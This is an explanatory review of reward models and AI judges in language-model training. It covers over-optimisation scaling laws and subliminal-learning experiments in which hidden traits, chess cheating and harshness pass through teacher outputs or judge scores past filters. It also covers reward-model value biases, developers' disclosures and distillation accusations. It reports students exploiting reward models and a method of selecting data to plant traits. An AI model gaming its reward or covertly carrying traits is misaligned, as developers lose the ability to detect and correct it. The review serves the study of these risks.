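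According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly can become stale even with unlimited data. Training finds the best fit to preferences about the student's early texts, which may be a poor fit for later ones.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the student changes and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. They assumed, without testing it, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

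### The size of the reward model and the student

With larger reward models, quality peaked higher and fell less afterward. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every reward model size, and only $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. Nvidia's December 2025 report on its Nemotron-Cascade models describes students that learned to exploit a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers, but did not do this with a 72-billion-parameter one.

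The student's size made surprisingly little difference. A student with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But both students' quality peaked at almost the same distance from their starting versions, and the gap between the reward model's score and true quality was about as large for both. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. They also warned that their formulas might fail for students able to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which theirs were too weak to do. Their students were versions of GPT-3, and current models are far more capable.

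A KL penalty did not improve the student's quality at any given distance from its starting point. It only made training settle earlier, as stopping it sooner would. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping sooner is still useful if the developer knows when to stop, but the reward model's score does not show when the student's quality peaks.

The amount of data helps determine where the peak is. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data gave higher quality and less over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They argue that with $M$ comparisons, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the KL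 divergence a developer should allow grows roughly as $\log M$.

The argument treats training as a selection problem. Limiting how far the student can move from its starting version limits how selective it can be about its answers, so its gain is at most roughly the square root of the KL divergence from that version. The $M$ comparisons also limit the gain, because they give information about at most $2M$ answers, and the expected quality of the best of $2M$ random answers grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Moving the student further than the data support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

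To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. When the labels had no noise, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest reward model, a formula with $\log M$ explained almost as much (99.0% compared with 99.2%), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, using 300,000 comparisons instead of 600 would raise it by only about 40%.

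Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by choosing among or reweighting answers that a fixed model had already written, without training a student. Both studies use a large reward model as the true standard, so its mistakes count as correct. The curves show how much is lost when a smaller model learns the large model's judgement, but not how far that judgement is from what people want. Real over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than the curves show.

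### Reward models that work for many students

Some evidence suggests that a reward model does not always need to match its student closely. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, two of them built from Google's Gemma, to train students from the Pythia and Llama families. All 24 combinations of student and reward model raised the true reward. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was among the best reward models for training Pythia-1B, ahead of a Llama-based one that scored higher on a public benchmark. A reward model can therefore be useful for training a student from another family, although these runs were short and the results were scored with another reward model.

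In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a reward model to be general from the start. Their method, POLAR, begins training without any preferences. The reward model is given three responses to the same prompt, two from one language model and one from another, and learns to score the pair from the same model higher than a mixed pair. The responses come from a large and varied collection of models. The reward model thus learns to recognise how similar two models' behaviour is, whatever that behaviour is.

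People then rank three answers to each prompt, and the reward model learns that the second-best is closer to the best than the worst is. To train a student, a developer supplies a good reference answer for every prompt, and the reward model scores the student's answer by comparing it with the reference.

POLAR's reward models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters, improved students from several model families. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4% to 56.3%. The average for Qwen2.5-32B, which is more than four times the size of the largest reward model, rose from 64.5% to 70.5%. In preference tests on creative writing, the 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer 85.5% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the strongest earlier reward models.

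These large gains, in students that the reward model was not built to match, are evidence against a strict rule that the two models must be closely related. But the reference answers contain much of the information about what makes an answer good, so Dou and colleagues tested an easier kind of transfer than Malik and colleagues did. A reward model with a reference answer mainly has to judge how similar the student's answer is to it, whereas a conventional reward model has to supply the whole standard itself, including any preferences inherited from the model it was built from. The method is less useful when no good reference answer is available, or when the developer wants the student to surpass the best available answers.

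Reward models can also work across languages. In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues trained reward models on preferences in one language and used them to train students to write summaries and hold conversations in another. Human raters preferred the trained students to the untrained ones, in the best cases more than 70% of the time. A reward model from a different language sometimes produced a better student than one from the same language. The experiments did not test whether the reward model and student have to be related, but they show that a reward model's scores can remain useful on text very different from its training data.

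## Experiments on unintended traits carried by a judge's scores

A signal that makes a student better at its task can also pass on unintended traits. Experiments since 2025 have tested an extreme form of this problem, called *subliminal learning*, in which a teacher model with a preference for owls or rude answers passes it to a student through material that never mentions owls or rudeness. The effect can be large when the teacher writes the student's training data, and is much smaller but still measurable when the teacher only scores what the student writes.

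### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then train a fresh copy of the model, which never sees the instruction about cats, on the remaining lists. After training, the copy names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

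In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) report that a preference for owls passed from teacher to student when both were derived from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this pattern by the starting weights that the teacher and student share.

Suppose a teacher model has only two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its liking for owls is $a$, and its tendency to write large numbers is $2a + b$. Raising $a$ by 0.1 increases the teacher's liking for owls by 0.1 and also raises its number tendency by 0.2. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match the teacher's numbers must also raise $2a + b$ by 0.2. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the numbers, so it raises $a$ by 0.08 and $b$ by 0.04. The student therefore gains four fifths of the teacher's increase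 in liking for owls. In another student, whose number tendency is $b - 2a$, the same training would lower $a$, and so its liking for owls, by 0.08.

The same reasoning applies to a real network when the changes are small. Let $\delta$ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let the matrix $J$ give the effect of each weight on the outputs used for training. Those outputs change by $J\delta$, and a gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction $J^{\top}J\delta$. The dot product of that direction and the teacher's change is $\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2$, which is never negative. The student therefore cannot start by moving away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student has different starting weights, because its $J$ is then different.

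### How closely related the models must be

Traits can also pass between unrelated models, which the guarantee does not cover, but the effect is usually far weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained hundreds of pairs of small models that differed in starting weights, order of training data, training texts, size or architecture. They counted how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When the teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When they had different starting weights and saw their data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

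The effect is also fragile in larger models. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In one of their tests, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. Before fine-tuning, the model's rate was 8.9%. The effect also faded when the addition was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when all the weights were trained, in a model of 160 million parameters, so it can occur without LoRA.

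Results differ for on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues gave teacher models a liking for bears and removed every text that mentioned bears. The student still picked up the liking in 26 of 30 pairs where teacher and student were different models. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of it than it did from a teacher built from its own base model.

Much of this transfer is fairly visible in the teacher's probabilities, which cover every possible next token, including "bear". When the experiment used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the training signal sharply reduced transfer within a model and nearly eliminated it from a small Pythia model to a larger one. A filter applied only to the text misses these names, but a developer who controls the training signal can remove them there too.

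Such data can transmit skills and behaviours as well as a favourite animal. Using related models, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess task. A student trained on the teacher's number lists and probabilities tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

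### A judge that only chooses between lists

A developer who uses AI feedback might expect to be safer, because the judge writes nothing that the student copies. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested this with two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The student, which had no planted preference, wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. The judge, which had been told that it loved a certain animal, then scored each continuation by

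$$\log p(\text{list} \mid \text{told it loves cats}) - \log p(\text{list} \mid \text{told it is a helpful assistant})$$

The list with the highest score became the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest score became the rejected answer. The score is the same log-ratio that underlies the implicit reward, but it compares the judge with and without an instruction instead of a model after and before training. If the judge gives a list a log-probability of −40.0 with the cat instruction and −40.5 without it, the score is 0.5, although neither log-probability measures anything about cats.

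Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per comparison. Picking the best and worst of five lists can convey up to $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3 bits, which is still far less than a text can convey.

They trained students in three ways: by imitating the preferred lists, by direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model), and by imitation followed by DPO. For each method, they also trained a student with the labels swapped. If the judge's choices pass on its liking for an animal, normal labels should raise the student's preference for that animal and swapped labels should lower it. The table gives both shifts, apparently in percentage points, relative to a control student whose judge had no favourite animal.

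| Animal | Imitation, normal / swapped | DPO, normal / swapped | Both, normal / swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.90 / −0.32 | +5.47 / −7.87 | +2.13 / −4.44 |
| Lion | +1.98 / −0.28 | +9.51 / −3.73 | +8.01 / −4.12 |
| Panda | +1.04 / −0.31 | +0.29 / −1.07 | +4.47 / −0.01 |

Every shift is in the expected direction. Under DPO, the gap between normal and swapped labels reaches 13 points for cats and lions but only 1.36 points for pandas. Magistrali and colleagues suggest that the judge's weaker initial liking for pandas may explain the smaller gap, but they do not establish this.

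A second round repeated the process, with the trained students writing new lists for the judge. After imitation, the gap grew for all three animals, for example from 2.26 to 3.72 for lions. After DPO it shrank for all three, for example from 13.34 to 8.24 for cats and from 1.36 to 0.18 for pandas. The claim in the paper's abstract that traits strengthen over repeated rounds is therefore true only of imitation.

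The method also differs from ordinary AI feedback because it subtracts the neutral score, which removes nearly everything the judge shares with a normal one and leaves mostly the planted trait. A developer would have no reason to do this. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the judge which of two lists better reflected its "inner preferences", the results were weaker and often went in the wrong direction. When the judge was biased only by its instructions, there was no test question on which the student trained on normal labels preferred cats more than the student trained on swapped labels did. When the judge was fine-tuned to have the preference, it passed to the student for lions and, less clearly, for pandas, but still not for cats.

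### A student that receives only scores

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) came closer to normal training by using a single judge and its full score. The students were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. The judge was the student's own base model, instructed or fine-tuned to have a favourite animal. The student wrote lists of made-up words or of numbers such as 3.41, and the reward was the judge's log-probability for each list.

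Training used GRPO. The student wrote eight lists for each prompt, and training made the lists with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The student never saw the name of the animal. The judge wrote nothing, and its score was a probability, so the experiment differs from asking a judge for a rating out of ten.

Any training of this kind changes a student's animal preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's favourite. To control for this, Kim and Choi trained students in pairs. Both students in a pair started from the same weights and answered the same prompts, but one was scored by a judge that preferred sloths, for example, and the other by a judge that preferred lemurs. They then measured how much higher a log-probability each student assigned to "sloth" than to "lemur" in sentences about its favourite animal.

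In one setting, this measure fell by 0.59 under the sloth judge and by 0.77 under the lemur judge. Both students moved towards lemurs, so testing only the sloth judge's student would have suggested that the judge had the opposite of its expected effect. The comparison shows that the sloth judge limited its student's move towards lemurs. Kim and Choi attribute half the difference between the two changes, here 0.09, to the judge.

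### Four stages from the judge to the answer

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages. The trait can fail to get through at any of them.

*Emission* means that the trait shows in the scores. The test compared disagreement between judges with different favourite animals to disagreement between judges with the same favourite. Judges with different favourites disagreed more in 45 of 46 settings. With made-up words, judges preferred strings that shared letters with their favourite animal's name. With numbers, the animal affected whether the judge preferred larger or smaller ones.

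*Absorption* means that the lists the judge favours are ones that move this particular student towards the animal. Let $d(c)$ be half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list $c$, and let $k(c)$ measure how far reinforcing that list shifts the student's preference. The effect of the first training step is then approximately

$$\eta \sum_c d(c)\,k(c)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the values of $d$ for four lists are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the student's values of $k$ are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, the sum is 0.6 and the trait gets through. If they are 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, the sum is zero. The judges disagree just as much in both cases, but in the second case their disagreement has no effect on the student's preference.

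*Transfer* means that these small pushes add up over training. They may not, because the student's lists and its response to them both change as it learns. In some settings the push reversed direction partway through.

*Behaviour* means that the shift appears in the student's answers. In the first eight pairs, one student's preference moved more than three times as far as another's, but only the student with the smaller shift changed its choices. The larger shift did not extend to the capitalised singular form of the animal's name, which a direct answer uses.

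### Results across 48 settings

The experiment had 48 settings, which combined two students, two ways of giving the judge its favourite, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two settings before applying any judge, because the untrained student followed the format in too few of its lists. Of the remaining 46 settings, 17 showed transfer in the judge's direction at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one in twenty such findings should be a false alarm. Another setting narrowly missed that threshold. Six of these 18 settings used only numbers.

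The typical shift was 0.035, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two animal names differed between the two students by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 7%. If the names were equally likely for one student, the ratio for the other would be about 52 to 48. Kim and Choi also sampled answers in twelve settings. The choice of animal changed in two of them, but neither result was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

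One experiment tested whether the judge's favourite caused the shift by splitting each reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the difference between them. Training on the average alone moved the students about as far overall as training on the full reward, but removed the transfer. The shift fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in another. This is good causal evidence, though it comes from only two settings with eight pairs of students each. Replacing the scores with ranks from one to eight made no detectable difference, so hiding the exact scores from the student would not help.

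Judges may pass on an association with a word more than a liking. When Kim and Choi told judges that they hated an animal, most of the judges' preferences about numbers stayed the same. In three of six settings, these judges' students still moved towards the hated animal. When judges named both animals and differed only in which one they liked, the effect on their scores was a fifth or less of the original.

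Changing the judge to a different model had a much clearer effect:

| Judge | Settings tested | Settings with transfer | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own model | 46 | 17 | 0.014 |
| Similar size, other family | 46 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 8 billion parameters, same family | 8 | 0 | −0.007 |
| 8 billion parameters, other family | 8 | 0 | 0.012 |

The larger judges were tested in eight settings where the student's own model, acting as judge, had produced transfer, with a mean shift of 0.041. All the larger judges still showed their favourite animal in their scores, but they favoured different lists from the student's own judge, and their preferences never correlated with that judge's above 0.12. Transfer therefore failed mostly because the student did not absorb the trait from the scores. A trait reaches the student only if it affects the scores of the lists that matter for that student.

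### Judges that like rude or harsh answers

Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with traits that a developer would want to avoid. They told one judge that it loved being harsh and thought about it constantly, and told its counterpart that it loved being gentle. Other pairs contrasted rude with polite and persuasive with neutral. The students still wrote only numbers or made-up words. Afterwards they completed sentences about how they reply.

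Of the twelve settings, each with 40 pairs of students, six showed a reliable shift at the end of training, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. The strongest shift was in a Qwen student whose judge favoured harshness. In three settings, all with Qwen, the choices implied by the student's probabilities moved towards rudeness or harshness at some point in training, by at most one percentage point. The measures sometimes disagreed, as in one of these three settings, where the student's probabilities for the bare adjectives moved towards politeness while its longer answers moved towards rudeness.

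These effects are very small, and they were found in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The task is also artificial, since developers don't reward chatbots for lists of random numbers, and few judges have such a strong preference for harshness. In normal training, such a judge would probably give harsh replies higher scores, which would change the student far more and be much easier to notice. Longer training does not necessarily strengthen the hidden effect. When Kim and Choi doubled the length of training in one setting, the shift peaked at 0.100 near step 48 and fell to 0.018 by step 160.

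The result is worth taking seriously because the usual checks would miss it. The student's training texts contain no rude words. The judge's scores mostly reflect what all judges share, which is ten to a hundred times larger than the part that carries the trait. Asking the finished student a few questions would rarely reveal a one-point change. A KL penalty does not block the effect, because the student needs to change only slightly to pick up the trait. The experiments show that traits can pass through a judge's scores even after a developer has tried to filter them out, but they do not show that this has ever mattered in a deployed system.

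### Checking a judge before training

Kim and Choi propose checking a judge before using it for training. The untrained student writes a set of texts, and the judge scores them twice, once when told to hold a certain disposition and once when told to hold the opposite. The difference between the scores measures emission. Comparing that difference with the student's response to each text measures absorption. The developer also checks whether a small shift could change the student's answers, since a student that almost never chooses the harsh option may continue to avoid it.

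The check was informative in the twelve settings with dispositions. The three with the weakest alignment between judge and student showed no transfer at any point. In the other nine, the student first moved in the predicted direction, though it sometimes reversed later. Across the 46 animal settings, predictions of transfer based on absorption were correct 57% of the time, while predicting no transfer in every setting would have been correct 61% of the time. The check is therefore better at predicting which way a student will first move than at showing whether a judge is safe to use.

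It also requires the developer to name each disposition in advance. As described, it tests whether a disposition would reach the student if the judge had it, not whether the judge has it. Asking the judge is not enough. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that stated a liking for bears at either the beginning or the end. Both kinds of teacher expressed about the same liking, but those trained with the statement at the beginning passed on much less of it.

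A different approach examines the labels. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that searches for an instruction that would explain a set of preference data. SALVE recovered instructions reflecting hidden traits such as sycophancy from pairs that another model had selected. Researchers don't have to guess the trait first, but they can use the method only after the labels have been collected.

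If a check finds a problem, the developer can replace the judge. Kim and Choi found that fine-tuning the same judge again with a different random seed could change the direction of transfer, and that rewording its instructions sometimes removed the effect. Neither remedy is predictable, and switching to the wording with the higher absorption score increased transfer in only 3 of 12 cases.

### Whether a developer can keep only the useful part

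Using a judge from another model family seems to be the simplest protection against hidden traits, but the student may learn less from it, since Malik and colleagues' student learned more from reward models of its own lineage. Shared lineage may therefore help transfer hidden traits as well as useful ones.

The two effects may have different causes. Judges from different families can recognise the same correct answer from its content, but a liking for sloths that shows only in the size of numbers depends on an accidental match between two networks. It may therefore be possible to separate the effects by taking only preference labels from an unrelated judge and using them to train a close relative of the student as the reward model, much as Malik and colleagues did. Kim and Choi's evidence suggests that such labels should carry little of the judge's hidden traits to the student, but nobody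 has tested the combination.

It may not always work. Ordinary text offers many more ways to encode a trait than lists of numbers do, and words have similar associations in different models. In 2026 Ishaq Aden-Ali and colleagues used a score much like Magistrali and colleagues' to select pairs from an existing preference dataset. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, the traits they selected for passed to different student models. Because they chose the pairs to carry a trait, the result is stronger evidence about sabotage than about accidental transfer.

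Choosing an unrelated teacher offers even less protection when the student learns from token probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that a liking for bears passed between most of the different models they tried. Removing the tokens that name the trait helped, but a disposition such as harshness isn't tied to a short list of words that could be removed. When the models are related, useful and harmful traits can transfer together. The same kind of training taught one of Dubiński and colleagues' student models to count letters and another to cheat at chess.

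Separating the two would require an experiment that plants the same trait in related and unrelated judges, has them train students on a real task, and measures both the gain on the task and the shift in the trait. Kim and Choi's lists have no right answers, and Malik and colleagues planted no traits, so it is still unknown how much, if at all, choosing an unrelated judge reduces the gain on the task.

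## What audits and company reports show about systems in use

Kim and Choi deliberately gave their judges a preference for sloths or for harshness. The reward models that developers download can also have preferences that nobody intended, and audits since 2025 have traced some of these to the language models that the reward models were built from. Developers' own reports show how far AI systems have taken over the work of human raters. Using one AI system to train another also became a political dispute in 2026, when American companies accused Chinese competitors of training on their models' output without permission.

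### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model can score any text, but there are too many possible texts to check them all. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, therefore chose a question with a short answer: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, about 256,000 tokens for a model based on Google's Gemma 2 and 128,000 for one based on Meta's Llama 3. This method, *exhaustive token search*, ranks every possible one-token answer, including ones a researcher would never think to test.

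They applied it to ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. One was ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues treated as the true measure of quality in their experiments.

The smallest of the ten, GRM-Gemma2-2B, gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE". It gave "JOY" 3.92, and by the Bradley-Terry formula that gap means a 65% chance of preferring "LOVE". Most of the lowest-scoring words were slurs or referred to violent crimes, with scores around −9.5. But "pathologist" and "blacks" both got −9.25, almost as low as "killers".

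Christian and colleagues found that the reward models systematically undervalued references to groups of people, such as "homosexuals", "Black people" and "Jews". They suggest that training for harmlessness may be the cause. If raters saw these words mostly in hateful answers, which they rejected, a reward model could have learned to penalise the words themselves. Another model trained to maximise that reward model's score might then avoid mentioning these groups at all, which is probably not what the raters wanted.

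### Freedom and love

Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom". To see whether this was part of a pattern, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the greatest thing and half about the worst. The study analysed the scores using lists of words that experts had sorted by the values they express. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while *communion* words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people.

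For the greatest thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The groups differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. With two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is greater than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

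Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models both put more communion words than agency words in their top ten answers on average, but the gap was wider for the Gemma-based ones. Their top ten included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 and 2.33 for the Llama-based ones. Christian and colleagues also found that Llama-based reward models favoured words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based ones favoured words about care, loyalty and sanctity. These results are less clear, because only the difference on care reversed as expected when the question was about the worst thing.

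The underlying language models differ in the same way. When Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to agency and communion nouns, Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns. The difference appeared in both the chat versions and the versions that had only been pretrained, so it existed before any training on preferences.

They then used the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities to infer the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. To stop tokens that neither model would ever write from dominating the results, they multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. A rise from 0.00001 to 0.0001 has the same log-ratio as a rise from 0.05 to 0.5, about 2.3, but after weighting the first counts for only 0.0001 and the second for 0.63. To check the method, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to favour ten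 words about authority. The weighted score found those words better than any other measure they tried.

Of the more than 85,000 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

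### How much preference data it takes to shrink the gap

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model. To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training and narrowed only during about the first third.

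When the training was repeated on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, the choice of dataset made little difference, but more comparisons left a smaller gap. Overcoming the difference between Llama and Gemma seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons or more.

That figure is specific to these two base models and these two values. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and training on 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between them and either of the other two groups. Two public reward models, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method that preserves some of the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its preferences. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with LoRA,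 and training all the weights instead might remove more of the difference.

The term "human preferences" describes the data that a reward model learned from, but only part of what determines its scores. People who compare two answers about tax returns or Python code reveal little about whether they value freedom above love. On questions the comparisons don't cover, the score depends on what the base model learned in pretraining, which is the inductive bias that Skalse and colleagues describe. Switching to a different base model can therefore change the values in the reward even if the preference labels stay the same.

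This does not make either reward model wrong, since people also disagree about freedom and love. But if two reward models learn from the same people's choices and rank the words differently, at most one can match what those people would have said. The audits measured only the reward models' scores. Christian and colleagues expect the difference to carry over to models trained on them, which is plausible because training favours whatever scores highest, but they did not train a student to test this. The difference is unlikely to explain why Malik and colleagues' student learned so little from some reward models, because all of those reward models descended from Llama.

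### What developers disclose about their own training

Most leading developers now describe some use of AI judgement in training. In many cases, people write the standard and an AI judge applies it, where previously people gave the verdicts themselves. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and explained that Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers, and that the results help train later versions. The method comes from Constitutional AI, but a long document that includes reasons has replaced the short list of principles.

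OpenAI's December 2024 paper *Deliberative Alignment* describes a similar arrangement for the o-series reasoning models. A judge model reads the company's safety policy along with the student's answer and supplies the reward. The judge is not shown the student's private reasoning, because rewarding that reasoning could teach the student to hide its real motives. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes combining signals from a reward model trained on human preference data and from a "critic", a language model that grades answers against written rubrics.

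Other developers give the judge known correct answers to compare against. For Qwen3, released in 2025, Alibaba used fixed rules where a program could check the result. For some other tasks, an older Qwen model compared the student's answer with a reference answer. Where no reference answer existed, Alibaba used a reward model trained on human preferences.

According to Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2, the model serves as its own judge during training. It compares pairs of its answers using several rubrics, including some that staff wrote for particular kinds of request. Moonshot continually retrained the judge on tasks with checkable results to keep it accurate as the model improved, hoping that better judgement on these tasks would carry over to matters of taste. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous.

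DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 reasoning model shows how a developer can limit such errors without removing them. DeepSeek used fixed rules to reward answers in mathematics and code. For general helpfulness, it trained a reward model on the preferences of its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek used this preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use led R1 to exploit it. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek was training its V3.2 model on scores from a judge that had a separate rubric for each prompt.

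Several developers also use one model's token probabilities to train another. Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models to match larger ones, partly on text the smaller models had written. Xiaomi trained specialist teachers for MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, and used their probabilities to grade the student's tokens, much as in the experiments on merging specialists.

These disclosures show that the practice is common and that its results are good enough to release. They are much weaker evidence about how AI feedback compares with human feedback. A company finishing a product has little reason to train a second copy on human labels alone for comparison, and the final model's performance also depends on its data, its size and many other choices.

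### A judge used without permission

In the cases above, the developer owns the teacher model or may use it freely. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude without permission to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic attributed to them more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's share was the smallest, at just over 150,000 exchanges. Some of its requests asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, which in Anthropic's words "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

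Anthropic based the attribution on network addresses, payment methods, coordinated timing and data attached to the requests, which it says led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It did not publish the underlying records or the number of grading tasks, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The exchanges could show only that Claude returned grades. How DeepSeek used the grades is a reasonable inference from the form of the requests.

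Grading against a rubric also passes on less of the teacher's standard than choosing freely between two answers, because whoever writes the rubric decides what counts as good and the judge only applies it. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's other requests had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic had certainly not trained it to do. A student can therefore learn from Claude's skill at evaluating answers without learning its values. This fits Anthropic's warning that models distilled in this way are unlikely to keep its safeguards, since a grade for a piece of code doesn't show which requests Claude would refuse.

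In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven companies and gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Reported use of Claude as a judge |
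|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | none described |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | none described |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | none described in this report |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | judging model outputs, scoring and filtering training data |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | judging the quality of certain answers |

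The periods differ in length, so the totals are not directly comparable. Most of the activity Anthropic describes involved collecting Claude's reasoning for student models to imitate, and grading appears to have been a small part. In one case, Zhipu allegedly collected solutions to security problems from another American developer's model and had Claude grade them, so the teacher and the judge came from different companies.

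Сизов (2026) reported in *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* that the accused companies had not responded to the earlier accusations by July 20. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not reply to questions sent outside office hours, according to 林 (2026) in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. Alibaba also did not immediately respond, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

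The Chinese government gave a fuller response after three US security agencies issued an advisory on September 8 that named six Chinese companies and described distillation as central to their work. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes the commerce ministry's reply that the claims were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that leading companies routinely apply to their own models. It objects to fraudulent accounts, broken terms of service and copying by competitors.

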